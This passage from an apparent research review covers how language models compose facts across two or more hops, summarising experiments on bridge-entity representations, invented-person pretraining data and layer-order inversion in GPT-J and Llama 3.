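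The form of the bridge state matters when the depth is fixed. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, fine-tunes the model on the new fact while pulling the bridge state at a chosen layer towards the state the original model produces when it reads the new entity's name. It uses no two-hop examples. Accuracy rose to between 62% and 71%, higher than the models' accuracy with their original facts. When Shi instead pulled the bridge state at the same layer towards the entity's token embedding, accuracy was only 25% to 27%.

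The right form for the bridge entity apparently depends on which layer reads it for the second hop, which would explain why this result seems to conflict with the one from looped networks. Token embeddings made the second hop work there, but a looped network sends the bridge entity back to its first layer, which normally receives embeddings. Layer 24 of an ordinary model receives states that many layers have already transformed.

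LEGIBLE also helped on Balesni and colleagues' questions about invented people, for whom the model has no old facts to interfere. With LEGIBLE, Llama 3 8B answered 49% of these two-hop questions correctly, compared with 17% after ordinary fine-tuning and 67% when the question named the real entity. The results show that a badly formed representation of the bridge entity can prevent a model from using a fact it has. But all the second facts came from pretraining, so the results don't show that the same problem explains failures on second facts learned only in isolation.

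### People who never appear in two-hop text

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim and colleagues controlled the pretraining text by inventing 100,000 people. They divided them into two groups and gave each person six attributes, as well as a friend and an enemy from the same group. They then trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on everyone's biography, and added text that combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for the first group only.

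Without any of this extra text, a model fine-tuned on single-fact questions correctly answered 97% of those about the second group, but only 1% of two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues then tried nine kinds of extra text about the first group. At best, two-hop accuracy reached 76% for members of this group who had not appeared in fine-tuning. It never rose above 2% for the second group.

Some of the added text made the models forget single facts about the second group, with accuracy falling as low as 37%. But forgetting can't fully explain the failures on two-hop questions about that group, because one Llama-style model still answered 99% of the single-fact questions about it correctly and only 1% of the two-hop questions. The same model answered 77% of the two-hop questions about the first group correctly.

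The result fits the exposure account, but like other splits by entity, it also fits the other two accounts. The models may not even have learned a general way to combine facts. The first group's pretraining text could already have contained many of the two-hop answers, and Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models learned associations for particular people.

Text that named the bridge entity (the friend) did not help on its own, and accuracy stayed at 2% even for the first group. One likely reason is that the model can look up a birthday from a name in the text without working out who the friend is. Text that left out the friend's name gave accuracies of 54% to 71%.

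The experiments with new facts in pretrained models show that not every part of a chain needs this exposure. John Doe had never appeared in two-hop text, but OLMo could still use his home city as a first hop and his job as mayor as a second. In both cases, the bridge entity was a city the model had already learned well. Karmim and colleagues could test for a similar effect by giving someone in the second group a friend from the first. If the storage account is right, a model that has learned to combine facts could then find the friend's birthday, because it would already have been trained to use that birthday as a second hop.

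### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

All these explanations assume that the network finds the bridge entity before the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this order on real facts in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using questions with two to four hops. They selected questions that the models answered correctly and whose individual facts the models also knew. To read a hidden state, they inserted it into a different prompt that led the model to describe the entity the state represented.

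For two-hop questions in Llama, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 4.6 on average, at the position of the question's subject. The answer became readable at layer 10.1, at the last position. For four-hop questions, the answer became readable before the first bridge entity, at layer 4.2 compared with layer 5.6.

Many individual questions do not follow the average pattern. Among questions where both entities were readable at some point, the answer became readable first in 37% of two-hop cases, 46% of three-hop cases and 70% of four-hop cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that models do not simply work through the hops in order. In their view, early layers recall many related entities at once, including possible answers, and later attention steps select among them. They explain back-patching as strengthening the early recall of the answer.

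This is good evidence that a pretrained model does not answer every question by completing one lookup before starting the next, but weaker evidence that it can look up a fact about the bridge entity before finding that entity. With real facts, the model may instead associate a singer directly with a country or remember a combined statement from its training text. The method can also produce a common country or city by chance when it reads a state from an early layer. Liu and colleagues filtered out unlikely readings and still found the reversal for four-hop questions in Llama. In GPT-J, however, the first bridge entity came before the answer on average for every number of hops.

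An early answer may also have little influence on the model's final output. When Liu and colleagues disrupted states in early layers, disrupting the last positions mattered more than disrupting the subject in GPT-J, but much less in Llama, the model with the clearer reversal. Even if pretrained models sometimes rely on direct associations of this kind, small networks trained on random graphs have none to rely on.
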